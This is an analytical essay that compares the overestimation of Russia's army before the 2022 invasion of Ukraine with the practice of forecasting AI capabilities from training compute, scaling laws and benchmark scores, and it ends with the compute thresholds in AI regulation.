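# What the misjudging of Russia's army in 2022 says about judging AI from benchmarks and compute

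## What was forecast in February 2022 and what happened

On 24 February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia had a far larger army, air force and defence budget than Ukraine, and many officials and analysts in the United States and Europe expected it to take Kyiv within days and win the war within weeks. Ukrainian forces held the city, and by early April the Russian troops around it were retreating. The misjudgment is now a much-discussed case in military assessment, the work of judging before a war how well a country's forces would fight.

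People who forecast the course of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. They often predict what a model will do in real work from things that can be counted, chiefly the computation that goes into the model and its scores on standard tests. It is an open question whether this reasoning fails where the military reasoning did. No established literature compares the two, so any parallel is an inference from two separate bodies of evidence, and some parallels do not hold.

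### Two forecasts

Western governments made two separate predictions about Ukraine that winter. The first, that Russia would invade, was right. Renz (2023) notes in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* that American and British intelligence foresaw an attempt at a full-scale invasion. The historian Hew Strachan, in his foreword to Cohen and O'Brien's *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), dates the first signs to late 2021. The agencies published their conclusions, partly to deter Russia, and shared the intelligence with Ukraine, where many in Kyiv struggled to believe it.

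In late January, the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, still did not think that Vladimir Putin had made a final decision, but said that he "clearly now has that capability" (Air Force Times, *Russia can now attack Ukraine with very little warning, Pentagon leaders warn*, 2022). Amateur and professional forecasters outside government were less sure than the agencies. Users of Metaculus, a website that pools probability estimates, put the chance of an invasion at 44% at the end of January, according to Astral Codex Ten (2022), a blog that follows forecasting sites.

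The other prediction concerned the course of the war, and forecasters did much worse on it. Commentators who were right about the invasion were not reliably right about the fighting. Astral Codex Ten graded several of them on both. The political commentator Richard Hanania put the chance of invasion at 65% on 2 February and at 95% just before it began, but expected far less fighting than followed. The strategist Edward Luttwak argued repeatedly that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine easily, and concluded that Putin was not foolish enough to try. Luttwak's estimate of the army was sound, but he wrongly forecast the decision to invade because the people making it had a worse estimate than his. Renz reports that the Kremlin seems to have expected negligible resistance and a quick change of government in Kyiv.

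The evidence for the two predictions also differed. Satellites can photograph an army gathering at a border, and its position bears directly on whether an attack is coming but is much weaker evidence of how well the soldiers will fight.

### Kyiv in 72 hours

The best-known prediction came from General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and America's most senior military officer. Fox News' *Gen. Milley says Kyiv could fall within 72 hours* relied on several unnamed congressional sources, who said Milley told lawmakers in closed briefings on 2 and 3 February that a full-scale invasion could bring down Kyiv within 72 hours and could kill 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian soldiers. The article gives no probability, and a claim that something could happen is hard to prove wrong. Later retellings were firmer, and Senator Angus King, recalling the briefings in May, said "would"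 instead of "could".

Renz cites press reports that some US intelligence officials also expected Kyiv to fall within days and the war to end after a few weeks. Mark Warner, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing in March that the European officials he had met in Munich shortly before the invasion had agreed with the Americans, particularly about control of the skies. The transcript is at the National Security Archive, a research library in Washington. How far independent experts shared the expectation is disputed.

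Russian columns drove on Kyiv from the north, where marshes straddle the border with Belarus and the ground had not frozen in late February. Strachan describes much of the landscape around the city as thick forest standing in water, unfit for mechanised warfare. By the first weekend there were reports that Ukrainian troops had repelled Russian paratroopers. Renz writes that poorly organised and ill-equipped units lost many soldiers and much equipment on the way to the capital. On 10 March, two weeks into the war and about when it had been expected to end, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency (the Pentagon's main intelligence arm), told Warner's committee that Russia had not achieved air superiority. On 3 April, 38 days after the invasion began, Kagan, Barros and Hird declared in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, April 3*, a bulletin of the Institute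 for the Study of War, that Ukraine had won the Battle of Kyiv. The Russians were withdrawing in poor order and leaving isolated soldiers behind.

The war went on in the east and south. Milley himself, Fox News reported in April, now told Congress that it could last years.

### Scoring the forecast

Milley gave no probability, but forecasters on Metaculus did, so we can measure how wrong the expectation was. On the first day of the war, their pooled estimate of the chance that Kyiv would fall to Russian forces by 1 April 2022 reached 90%. It was 69% on 28 February and 14% on 14 March, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), and 2% a week later, according to its *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022). The city did not fall by 1 April or later that year, and a separate Metaculus question, *Will Kyiv be under Russian control before 2023?*, closed with the answer No.

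A common way to grade such estimates is the squared-error score, or Brier score. It equals (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability, between 0 and 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who knows nothing and answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Since Kyiv did not fall, *o* is 0 and each score is the square of the forecast.

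| Date in 2022 | Estimated chance that Kyiv would fall by 1 April | Squared-error score |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February (highest value) | 90% | 0.81 |
| 28 February | 69% | 0.48 |
| 14 March | 14% | 0.02 |
| 21 March | 2% | 0.0004 |
| Coin flip, any date | 50% | 0.25 |

For the first days of the war, the pooled forecasts of serious hobbyists were considerably worse than a coin flip.

This does not prove that they reasoned badly. A forecaster who says 90% on many occasions and is right nine times in ten gets an average score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 0.09, which is very good, but still scores 0.81 on each miss. The Kyiv forecast might have been one of those misses. Other forecasts that failed in the same weeks add little evidence. On 28 February Metaculus users also gave a 71% chance that at least three of six large Ukrainian cities would fall by June, and users of Polymarket, a betting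 site, gave Volodymyr Zelensky a 42% chance of still being president on 22 April. All these forecasts depended on one belief about the strength of the Russian army. If that belief was wrong, they would tend to fail together, so a dozen such failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

Astral Codex Ten found it odd that the estimate sank almost every day on its way from 90% to 2%, since a forecaster who can see a trend coming should jump to the end of it at once. Old estimates may have lingered in the Metaculus average, but prices on Polymarket, which does not average in this way, drifted similarly. A reader of the blog offered the simpler explanation that, with a fixed deadline, each day the city stands leaves fewer days on which it can fall, so the probability should decline even if nobody learns anything about either army.

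If the risk to Kyiv was the same every day, most of the decline came from people changing their minds about the war rather than from the shorter time left. Suppose that risk added up to 90% over the 36 days from 24 February to 1 April. The city's chance of surviving all 36 days would be 0.1, and its chance of surviving any 18 of them would be the square root of 0.1, or about 0.32. On 14 March, with 18 days left, the estimate should then have been about 68%, but it was 14%. The assumption of a constant risk is crude. People who expected the city to fall in three days put nearly all the risk at the start, so they had reason to change their minds within the first week.

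Forecasters appear to have given up on a quick capture of Kyiv but to still have believed that Russia could take much of urban Ukraine. Between 28 February and 14 March, their estimate for Kyiv fell by 55 percentage points, while their estimate for three of the six cities went from 71% to 70%.

### "Grossly wrong"

Berrier had to explain the failure twice that spring, and his two explanations differed. At the hearing on 10 March, he said he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight because he thought they were less ready than they should have been. He called this "a bad assessment on my part". Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, said the agencies had correctly judged that Putin was underestimating Ukrainian resistance, but had done less well at predicting his own army's problems.

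Two months later, King raised the matter again at an Armed Services Committee hearing on 10 May 2022, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 117-960*. He praised the warning of the invasion, then recalled testimony that Kyiv would fall in three or four days and that the war would last two weeks, which he called "grossly wrong". He acknowledged that the will to fight is a lot harder to assess than the number of tanks. Berrier accepted the phrase but said that no assessment by the intelligence agencies had found that Ukrainians lacked the will to fight. He said senior analysts had looked at Ukraine's capacity to fight, given the forces on each side, and thought that it would not go well. When Berrier added that the agencies had done a great job, King asked how he could possibly say so. Berrier answered that the operation as a whole had seen many more successes than failures.

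Berrier and King disagreed partly because they were judging different forecasts. Berrier counted the warning of the invasion in his total, while King had already set it aside. Berrier's two statements may also be compatible, since in March he spoke of his own doubts and in May of formal assessments. But even as an estimate of capacity rather than will, the forecast was poor because it missed by so much.

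Earlier in the May session, Berrier had given Senator Tim Kaine a better explanation. He said analysts could see Russia's growth since the early 2000s, its wars in Chechnya, Georgia and Syria, and its military reforms from the outside. They had not seen from the inside that it was a "hollow force", which lacked effective doctrine, training for leaders and a corps of non-commissioned officers (the sergeants and corporals who lead small units). Unlike the answer about Ukrainian will, this one attributes the error to a gap between what the Russian army owned and what it could do.

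The error may have delayed help for Ukraine. King believed that a better forecast would have led the United States to help earlier. O'Brien and his co-author Eliot Cohen go further, arguing that pessimism about Ukraine's chances restricted the supply of arms before the invasion and slowed it afterwards. Renz is more cautious and says such a claim is hard to verify with hindsight.

### From what a force owns to what it can do

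Scholars had described the gap behind the "hollow force" well before 2022. In a 2007 passage that Renz quotes, the political scientist Risa Brooks defined military effectiveness as the gap between what a state's resources suggest it might do and what it can do in battle. On this definition, two armies with identical equipment can differ in effectiveness, and an army with fewer resources can be more effective than one with more. Even an exact count of resources therefore cannot measure effectiveness, because it leaves out what the army can do in battle.

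The same gap can appear in AI, and it helps to distinguish input counts, test results and effectiveness in use. An input count measures resources, such as defence spending or the size of an air force. Strachan cites figures that gave Russia 1,857 combat aircraft to Ukraine's 160 before the war. A test result measures performance under arranged conditions, such as when pilots bomb marked targets on a practice range. Effectiveness in use is what the force achieves in war, and after two weeks the Russian air force had not won control of the sky. Input counts and test results are paper metrics when people use them to stand for effectiveness in use.

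For AI, the most common input count is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A rule of thumb for language models is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or fragment of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The usual test result is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A programming benchmark might consist of several hundred real software bugs, with a point for every fix that passes the project's automatic checks. Effectiveness in use would be whether a company that gives its programmers the model produces working software sooner or at lower cost.

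Each step in this chain can fail separately. Two states can spend the same amount on forces that perform very differently in exercises. Similarly, developers who use the same amount of compute can get different scores because one had better data or methods. The step from test to use raises a further difficulty, which two terms from psychologists who study mental tests help describe.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. An exercise in which the defenders have orders to lose measures how well the attackers follow a script, and is weak evidence of their skill against an enemy who resists. A programming benchmark has the same weakness if the published fixes were in the model's training data, since a high score may then reflect memory. Predictive validity is the degree to which a test result predicts performance in use. A test can have either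 kind of validity without the other. It may measure marksmanship perfectly and predict little about a battle that depends on fuel and radios. A crude test of physical fitness may predict which units fight well, but only because well-led units also keep fit.

In these terms, Strachan's criticism of the forecasts for Ukraine is about predictive validity. Analysts used peacetime measurements to predict what forces would do in war, although a state at war looks for the enemy's weak points and avoids matching strength with strength. Predictive validity is also the harder of the two to establish for an army, because checking it means comparing test results with wars, and most armies fight few of them. AI developers can gather evidence about performance in use quickly because customers use their models every day, though a newer model may have replaced the old one before anyone has analysed the evidence.

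## From troop numbers and spending to a forecast of quick victory

The forecast of a quick Russian victory started from an order of battle, a list of a military's units, personnel and equipment. A common source was *The Military Balance*, a yearbook in which the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, tallies each country's soldiers and weapons. In the foreword to Cohen and O'Brien, Strachan thinks generations of analysts have begun with such tallies because they are exact, and have neglected will and morale, which are harder to count, though he grants that analysts have good reason to consult the yearbook. The flaw in this habit seldom showed during the Cold War, because the two sides never fought each other.

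### The tallies

On 4 February 2022 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published a typical comparison, *How Do the Militaries of Russia and Ukraine Stack Up?* (Masters and Merrow, 2022). It set out the two countries' forces as they stood in November 2020.

| | Russia | Ukraine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active-duty troops | 900,000 | 209,000 | 4.3 |
| Reserve troops | 2,000,000 | 900,000 | 2.2 |
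| Tanks and infantry fighting vehicles | 9,780 | 2,172 | 4.5 |
| Artillery | 5,725 | 1,962 | 2.9 |
| Surface-to-surface missile launchers | 151 | 90 | 1.7 |
| Combat aircraft, including attack helicopters | 1,857 | 160 | 11.6 |
| Main warships and submarines in the Black Sea | 12 | 1 | 12 |

Russia had more of everything, and its advantage in the air looked overwhelming. In early March, *Russia's war on Ukraine* (Przetacznik and Tothova, 2022), a briefing for the European Parliament, gave somewhat different figures, with 196,000 Ukrainian troops instead of 209,000 and 1,391 Russian aircraft to Ukraine's 132, but the ratios hardly change. This agreement may have made the tallies look like a better guide to the war than they were, since both measure what each state owned.

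Masters and Merrow wrote that success would depend not just on numbers but also on training, leadership, logistics, morale, foreign aid, civilian resistance, weather and terrain. But they gave no figures for these other factors, and their comments on quality favoured Russia, whose army had modernised since 2008 and fought in Syria. They judged Russia's military "far superior".

Nobody seems to have published the whole calculation behind the forecast, but the articles of that winter imply roughly this reasoning. Russia has more than four times as many troops as Ukraine in total, and an attacker supposedly needs only three times as many. If Russia's troops are also at least as good as Ukraine's, the attack will succeed, and a wide margin means that it will succeed quickly. Strachan quotes a *Financial Times* article of 30 December 2021 that went in one sentence from Russia's "military superiority"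 to its overrunning Ukraine's army in weeks.

### The three-to-one rule

The threshold in this calculation comes from an old rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times as many troops as the defender to win. Its origin is uncertain. Strachan mentions a suggestion that it was a Prussian army tactical principle in the late nineteenth century, but thinks it more likely that someone extrapolated it from equations the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. The Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* (2019) traces it instead to the American Civil War.

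The evidence for the three-to-one rule is poor. The American military historian Trevor Dupuy could find no historical basis for it, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Questioning The Validity Of The 3-1 Rule Of Combat* (2017). In the US Army's version, an attacker with three-to-one odds wins only half the time, so one with worse odds should usually lose. The institute checked this against 243 engagements, nearly all of them field battles. In 13 of them, the attacker had between about a quarter and a half as many troops as the defender, and the attacker won 7 of those 13.

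The Dupuy Institute has far fewer cases from recent wars. In its *Post-World War II Cases from the Division-level Database* (2019), attackers won all five battles at odds between 2.6 and 2.9 to one, but only one of the two at slightly over three to one. Iraq's attack on the Saudi town of Khafji in 1991 failed at those odds, and Iraqi forces also made the other three failed attacks in the collection. This suggests that who was attacking mattered more than the odds, though the institute hesitates to draw conclusions from so little data.

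Numbers may matter more than these win rates suggest. An outnumbered general usually attacks only with some other advantage, such as surprise or better troops, so past battles at low odds were unusually favourable to the attacker. A commander ordered to attack at the same odds without such an advantage would probably do worse.

Strachan objects to the three-to-one rule because commanders have very rarely had that advantage, and Russia did not have it in 2022. Analysts who thought it did were using paper strengths, which in most armed forces do not match the forces available for combat. If the rule is as misleading as he says, Russia's lack of a three-to-one advantage was no reason to expect its defeat, but it does show that the forecast did not meet the standard it was based on.

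The rule also makes more sense for the place where an attack happens than for a whole country. Suppose each side has ten brigades on a front of ten equal sectors. The attacker can send three brigades against one in a single sector and still have seven to face nine in the others. An army with no overall advantage can therefore have three-to-one odds where it attacks, and a larger army can lose those odds by attacking in too many places at once. Strachan holds that Russia neither had nor sought this kind of local superiority. Nobody could have determined from national totals whether it would.

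### The force at the border

The 900,000 Russians included the navy and 180,000 people in command and support, few of whom could take part in a land war in Ukraine. Przetacznik and Tothova put the army itself at 280,000. In early March, they estimated that 150,000 Russian soldiers were in Ukraine and about 20,000 more were ready in reserve. Before the invasion, Masters and Merrow reported estimates ranging from about 60,000 land troops to 130,000 troops of all kinds. Strachan uses a *Financial Times* figure of 175,000.

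Ukraine's total shrinks too, but by much less. IISS counted 196,600 active personnel, according to *From ground troops to fighter aircraft*, a summary by the Indian news site Firstpost. Of these, 125,600 were ground troops, 35,000 were in the air force and 15,000 were in the navy, which leaves about 21,000 others. If most of those were airborne and special forces, who also fight on land, Ukraine had nearly 150,000 land troops, about as many as the invasion force of 150,000 to 175,000.

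Some analysts did count the units that would fight. Cohen and O'Brien quote a pre-war article that counted more than 120 Russian battalions and 50 to 60 Ukrainian ones. A ratio between 2 and 2.4 is much closer to the truth than 4.3, but it is a fair comparison only if the battalions were alike, and many of the Russian ones were short of soldiers. War on the Rocks, an American defence website, later put the invasion force at more than 150 battalion tactical groups (battalions reinforced with units such as artillery). That was nearly all of Russia's peacetime force structure, but it was still too small to occupy Ukraine.

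More than two years earlier, Michael Kofman, who studied the Russian military at CNA, an American research organisation, and Richard Connolly, an economist at the University of Birmingham, had warned against relying on national totals. *Why Russian Military Expenditure Is Much Higher Than Commonly Understood* (Kofman and Connolly, 2019) pointed out that specific forces, not "notional forces logged in Excel spreadsheets", carry out an operation in a specific place. (Similarly, an AI company's total computing power is not the training compute of any one model.) Kofman and Connolly meant this as a reason to take Russia more seriously. Its conscripts might be worse on average than Western volunteers, but it had achieved its aims in Crimea in 2014 and Syria in 2015 with forces assigned to the task. In 2022, the task required nearly the whole army, so Russia could no longer choose only suitable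 units.

Even Kofman, writing with Jeffrey Edmonds in a February 2022 article that Strachan quotes, argued that Ukraine was too vast for its inferior force to defend effectively. Strachan answers that Ukraine's size was a much greater problem for the attacker. If 175,000 soldiers spread along a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres, there are 175 per kilometre, and nobody is left to advance into the country or guard the roads behind.

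### How the choice of count changes the answer

Lanchester's equations show how much depends on which soldiers an analyst counts. Let *R* and *U* be the numbers of Russian and Ukrainian soldiers still fighting, and let *r* and *u* be the rates at which one Russian and one Ukrainian soldier put enemies out of action. If every soldier can fire at any enemy, each side's losses are proportional to the number of people shooting at it:

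d*R*/d*t* = −*uU* and d*U*/d*t* = −*rR*

Dividing the first equation by the second gives *rR* d*R* = *uU* d*U*. Integrating this shows that *rR*² − *uU*² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, Ukraine runs out of soldiers first, and if it is negative, Russia does. Ukraine therefore holds if

*u*/*r* > (*R*/*U*)²

This is Lanchester's square law. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more people. The last column of the table shows how many times more effective each Ukrainian soldier or battalion must be than a Russian one for the two sides to be evenly matched.

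| What the analyst counts | Russia | Ukraine | Ratio | Break-even effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All active troops | 900,000 | 209,000 | 4.3 | 18.5 |
| Battalions | 120 | 55 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Whole army against land troops | 280,000 | 150,000 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Invasion force (high estimate) against land troops | 175,000 | 150,000 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Invasion force (low estimate) against all active troops | 150,000 | 196,600 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

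Going by the national totals, a Ukrainian soldier would have to be worth 18.5 Russians, which hardly anyone would believe. An analyst who mistakenly starts from those totals therefore has little reason to study morale or training, because no plausible finding about them could change the forecast. If the analyst counts the invasion force instead, Ukrainians need to be only 1.4 times as effective, and a moderate difference in training, motivation or command could decide the war.

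It also made victory look quick. Suppose that soldiers on both sides are equally effective. When 900,000 fight 209,000, the larger force destroys the smaller and loses about 25,000 people, or 3%. When 175,000 fight 150,000, the larger force still wins, but it loses about 85,000, almost half its strength, and the battle lasts more than five times as long. (The winner's survivors number √(*R*² − *U*²), and the duration is proportional to the inverse hyperbolic tangent of *U*/*R*.)

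This arithmetic illustrates how sensitive the answer is to the count, but it is not a validated model of the war. Soldiers spread along 1,000 kilometres cannot all fire at one another, and the equations leave out terrain, supply, retreat and reinforcement. Lanchester also had a linear law for fighting in which soldiers meet one at a time. Under that law, the break-even values would be 4.3 for the national totals and 1.2 for the high estimate of the invasion force. The institute reports that Dupuy's research suggested a limit to how much superior numbers help. Any of these changes would make the count matter less, but an analyst would still have to choose the right count.

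The relevant troop count also changes during a war. Pre-war tallies listed 900,000 Ukrainian reservists. By 2025, Ukraine had about 880,000 people on active duty, according to a figure from Zelensky in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Comparing the Size and Capabilities of the Russian and Ukrainian Militaries*. By then, Russia had roughly 600,000 troops in or near Ukraine, more than three times its invasion force, and was taking an average of 5.5 square miles a day.

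### Spending at market prices and at Russian prices

The imbalance looked even larger in military spending. Przetacznik and Tothova put 2021 spending at $62.2 billion for Russia and $4.3 billion for Ukraine, a ratio of more than 14 to one.

Analysts get such figures by converting roubles into dollars at the market exchange rate. Kofman and Connolly argued that this greatly understates what Russia spends. They thought the method must be wrong because it put Russia's budget at about $60 billion a year, roughly the same as Britain's, even though Russia maintained over a million personnel and bought far more weapons than Britain did.

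Kofman and Connolly explained that market exchange rates suit goods that countries trade, but Russia spent most of its military budget at home, on things such as soldiers' labour and Russian-made weapons, which cost less than their American equivalents. They therefore used purchasing power parity (PPP), the exchange rate at which a sum of money buys the same amount in both countries. In 2019 a dollar cost 65 roubles on the market, but the International Monetary Fund calculated that 23.4 roubles bought as much in Russia as a dollar did in America. Dividing 65 by 23.4 gives about 2.8, so $60 billion at the market rate becomes about $167 billion at PPP. Kofman and Connolly estimated that Russia had spent $150 to $180 billion a year over the previous five years, or perhaps $200 billion with hidden spending. At PPP the United States spent about four times as much as Russia, compared with ten times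 at market rates.

Market exchange rates can also get the direction of change wrong. When the rouble fell sharply in 2014 and 2015, Russia's military spending shrank in dollars but grew in roubles. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute whose dollar rankings Kofman and Connolly criticised, also publishes growth in real terms, which for Russia was 30% between 2010 and 2019. Chatham House, another London think tank, agrees that PPP measures the size of Russia's spending more accurately. Defence economists have long argued over such conversions, as IISS's *Military Expenditure* (2022) notes.

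Kofman and Connolly have the better argument when Russia is compared with a rich country. Their argument matters less for a war between Russia and Ukraine, because prices were low in Ukraine too, so converting at PPP raises both budgets and may barely change the ratio between them. The PPP figure mainly made Russia look more formidable beside the members of NATO.

Neither method measures how well an army uses what it buys, and PPP can add another error. If a Russian conscript costs a third as much as an American volunteer, a simple PPP conversion values the two about equally, although the conscript may be much less skilled. The IMF's rate also reflects prices across the whole economy, and the gap between countries in the price of tanks may be larger or smaller. Both methods count money spent on nuclear submarines, which were no use outside Kyiv, and money that officials stole. Kofman and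 Connolly acknowledged that military power is very hard to measure because it depends so much on context.

### How well such counts have predicted wars

Political scientists have compared countries' resources with the results of past wars and found that resources are a poor predictor of who wins. Biddle (2006), in *Military Power*, wrote that the standard measures of capability are "no better than coin flips" at predicting military outcomes.

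A large advantage may still matter. A weak state often gives in to a much stronger one without fighting, so few of the cases in which resources would have been decisive become wars. A test that records only which side had more resources also leaves out the size of the gap. Still, Biddle's finding is hard to reconcile with the 90% chance that Metaculus users gave to the fall of Kyiv, unless they had good evidence of something besides Russia's size.

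More elaborate methods have also failed. Before the 1991 Gulf War, academics, government analysts and senior officers used computer models, historical analogies and professional judgment to estimate how many Americans would be killed or wounded. Biddle reports that the best estimate was more than twice the actual number and the next best was six times too high. Most were more than ten times too high, and some official projections more than 200 times. As in 2022, the forecasters overrated a heavily equipped army, although in 1991 that army, Iraq's, was defending.

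Biddle attributes such errors to the neglect of force employment, the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its equipment. Since about 1900, firepower has been too deadly for large groups of troops to move in the open and survive for long. Armies that cope use what he calls the modern system. Their small units disperse, move from cover to cover and act independently, while supporting fire suppresses the enemy. Commanders hold reserves and defend in depth. An army that cannot do these things loses its soldiers before their numbers can have an effect, so superior numbers can be decisive or almost irrelevant, depending on how the army fights. Biddle also denies that military capability is a single quantity, since a force that can defend its own territory cannot necessarily conquer a neighbour's.

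Michael Beckley, another American political scientist, also found material resources a poor predictor, but explained it differently. According to The Wilson Quarterly's (2010) summary of his study, counting resources leaves out economic development, which brings technology, infrastructure and educated leaders. Once Beckley held output per person constant, democracy and Western culture no longer explained differences in military power. His later work on net resources multiplies a country's total output by its output per person. If two countries each produce $1 trillion a year, but one has 100 million people and the other has 20 million, the smaller country scores five times as high on this measure, because it uses fewer of its resources to feed and govern its population.

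Beckley treats America's defeat in Vietnam as an exception to his rule that rich countries beat poor ones. The defeat fits Biddle's theory, because the North Vietnamese used their poor equipment well. Ukraine in 2022 is a similar case. It was poorer per person than Russia as well as smaller, so Beckley's measure would have favoured Russia even more strongly than a comparison of total output. Biddle's theory allows for what happened, but an analyst could have used it to make a forecast only by knowing beforehand how well each army would fight.

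Renz points out that specialists on Russia knew the limits of counting men and equipment, which scholars had warned about since at least the 1960s. But morale, leadership and corruption change over time, and their effect depends on the particular war, so it is hard to know in advance. Scholars have tried mathematical models and broader assessments of many factors, but Renz thinks none has solved the problem.

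## From compute and benchmark scores to AI forecasts

AI forecasters also begin with a count of resources, but they know more about the effects of those resources than military analysts did in early 2022. Developers can train hundreds of small models by the same method with different amounts of compute and measure the results. Nobody can run similar experiments to measure how much an extra brigade adds in a war. Forecasters usually estimate prediction error from training compute, then benchmark scores from prediction error, and then extend the trend in scores to estimate a date. The first of these estimates is much more reliable than the others.

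### From compute to prediction error

The rule of six operations per parameter per token comes from counting the arithmetic. For each parameter, a model does one multiplication and one addition to process a token, then about four more operations to work out how to adjust the parameter. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, training compute is therefore about 6*ND*. Meta trained the largest version of its 2024 model Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That took 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

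During training, the model predicts each next token of a text. Its error, or loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula, known as a scaling law, to the results:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

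The 1.69 is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. The other two terms shrink as the model and the text grow.

Loss falls slowly as compute grows. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla formula gives a loss, *L*, of 1.86. Ten times the compute, split evenly between a larger model and more text, lowers it to 1.81. The typical probability the model assigns to the right next token (the geometric mean, *e* to the power of −*L*) rises from 15.6% to 16.4%. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) later refitted the formula and found different constants but a curve of the same shape.

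Developers can use such curves to forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. Military analysts have no method this precise, so the comparison with the Russian case fails at this step.

Even here, total compute is not enough to predict the loss, because the formula contains *N* and *D* separately. Hoffmann and colleagues compared two DeepMind models trained with about the same compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on almost five times the text. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects.

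### From prediction error to benchmark scores

The relationship between loss and benchmark scores is less regular. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and earns a point only for the right final answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve about 1% of such problems. At 90% it will solve 12%, at 95% it will solve 36%, and at 99% it will solve 82%. Someone who plotted only the scores would see almost no progress for several generations of models and then a leap, although the underlying skill had improved steadily. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such scoring rules explain many apparent leaps.

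OpenAI had mixed success with this step. It predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. But on hindsight neglect, a test of whether a model can judge if a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had done worse the larger they were. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

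Since 2024, developers have also raised scores in ways the scaling law does not cover. They reward models for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, and let them reason at length before answering. Scores can also rise without further training through elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and effort used to draw out what a model can do.

### Comparing companies

Compute predicts scores best when one developer sticks to one method. Models from different companies can score about the same despite a tenfold difference in compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares the two models'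 scores.

| | Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51.1% | 59.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.8% | 90.2% |

DeepSeek put the cost of the training run at $5.6 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. The figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, so it understates what the company spent to develop V3. As with Russia's defence budget, the total depends on what the analyst includes and at what price. The compute figure does not have this problem, and it still shows a large difference in efficiency.

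In autumn 2026, Meta was spending far more than Anthropic on buildings and equipment, but its Muse Wonder model scored lower on benchmarks than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, 2026). It gave Muse Wonder 44 (*Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026). Meta's capital expenditure was $72 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 it told investors to expect between $115 billion and $135 billion for the year, much of it for AI. Anthropic announced in February that it had raised $30 billion, one of the largest private financing rounds ever but only about a quarter of Meta's planned spending for the year.

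This is weaker evidence than the DeepSeek case. Meta's equipment also serves its advertising business and will last for years. Anthropic rents much of its computing from Amazon and Google, whose budgets pay for the buildings, and it also had revenue from customers, so it could spend more than it raised. Artificial Analysis tested Fable at its highest setting but did not test Muse Wonder Full, the stronger version of Meta's model. A company's total budget is also a poor guide to the compute behind one model. Still, ranking the two companies' models by capital spending would have put them in the wrong order.

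Both comparisons test only the link between an input count and a test result, not whether the model with the higher score is more useful.

### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers nevertheless use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer may contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, including compute for later fine-tuning, and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

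Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, objected in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 illustrate the objection. Llama 3.1 is well above the European compute threshold and DeepSeek-V3 is well below it, but DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 on the benchmarks in the table.

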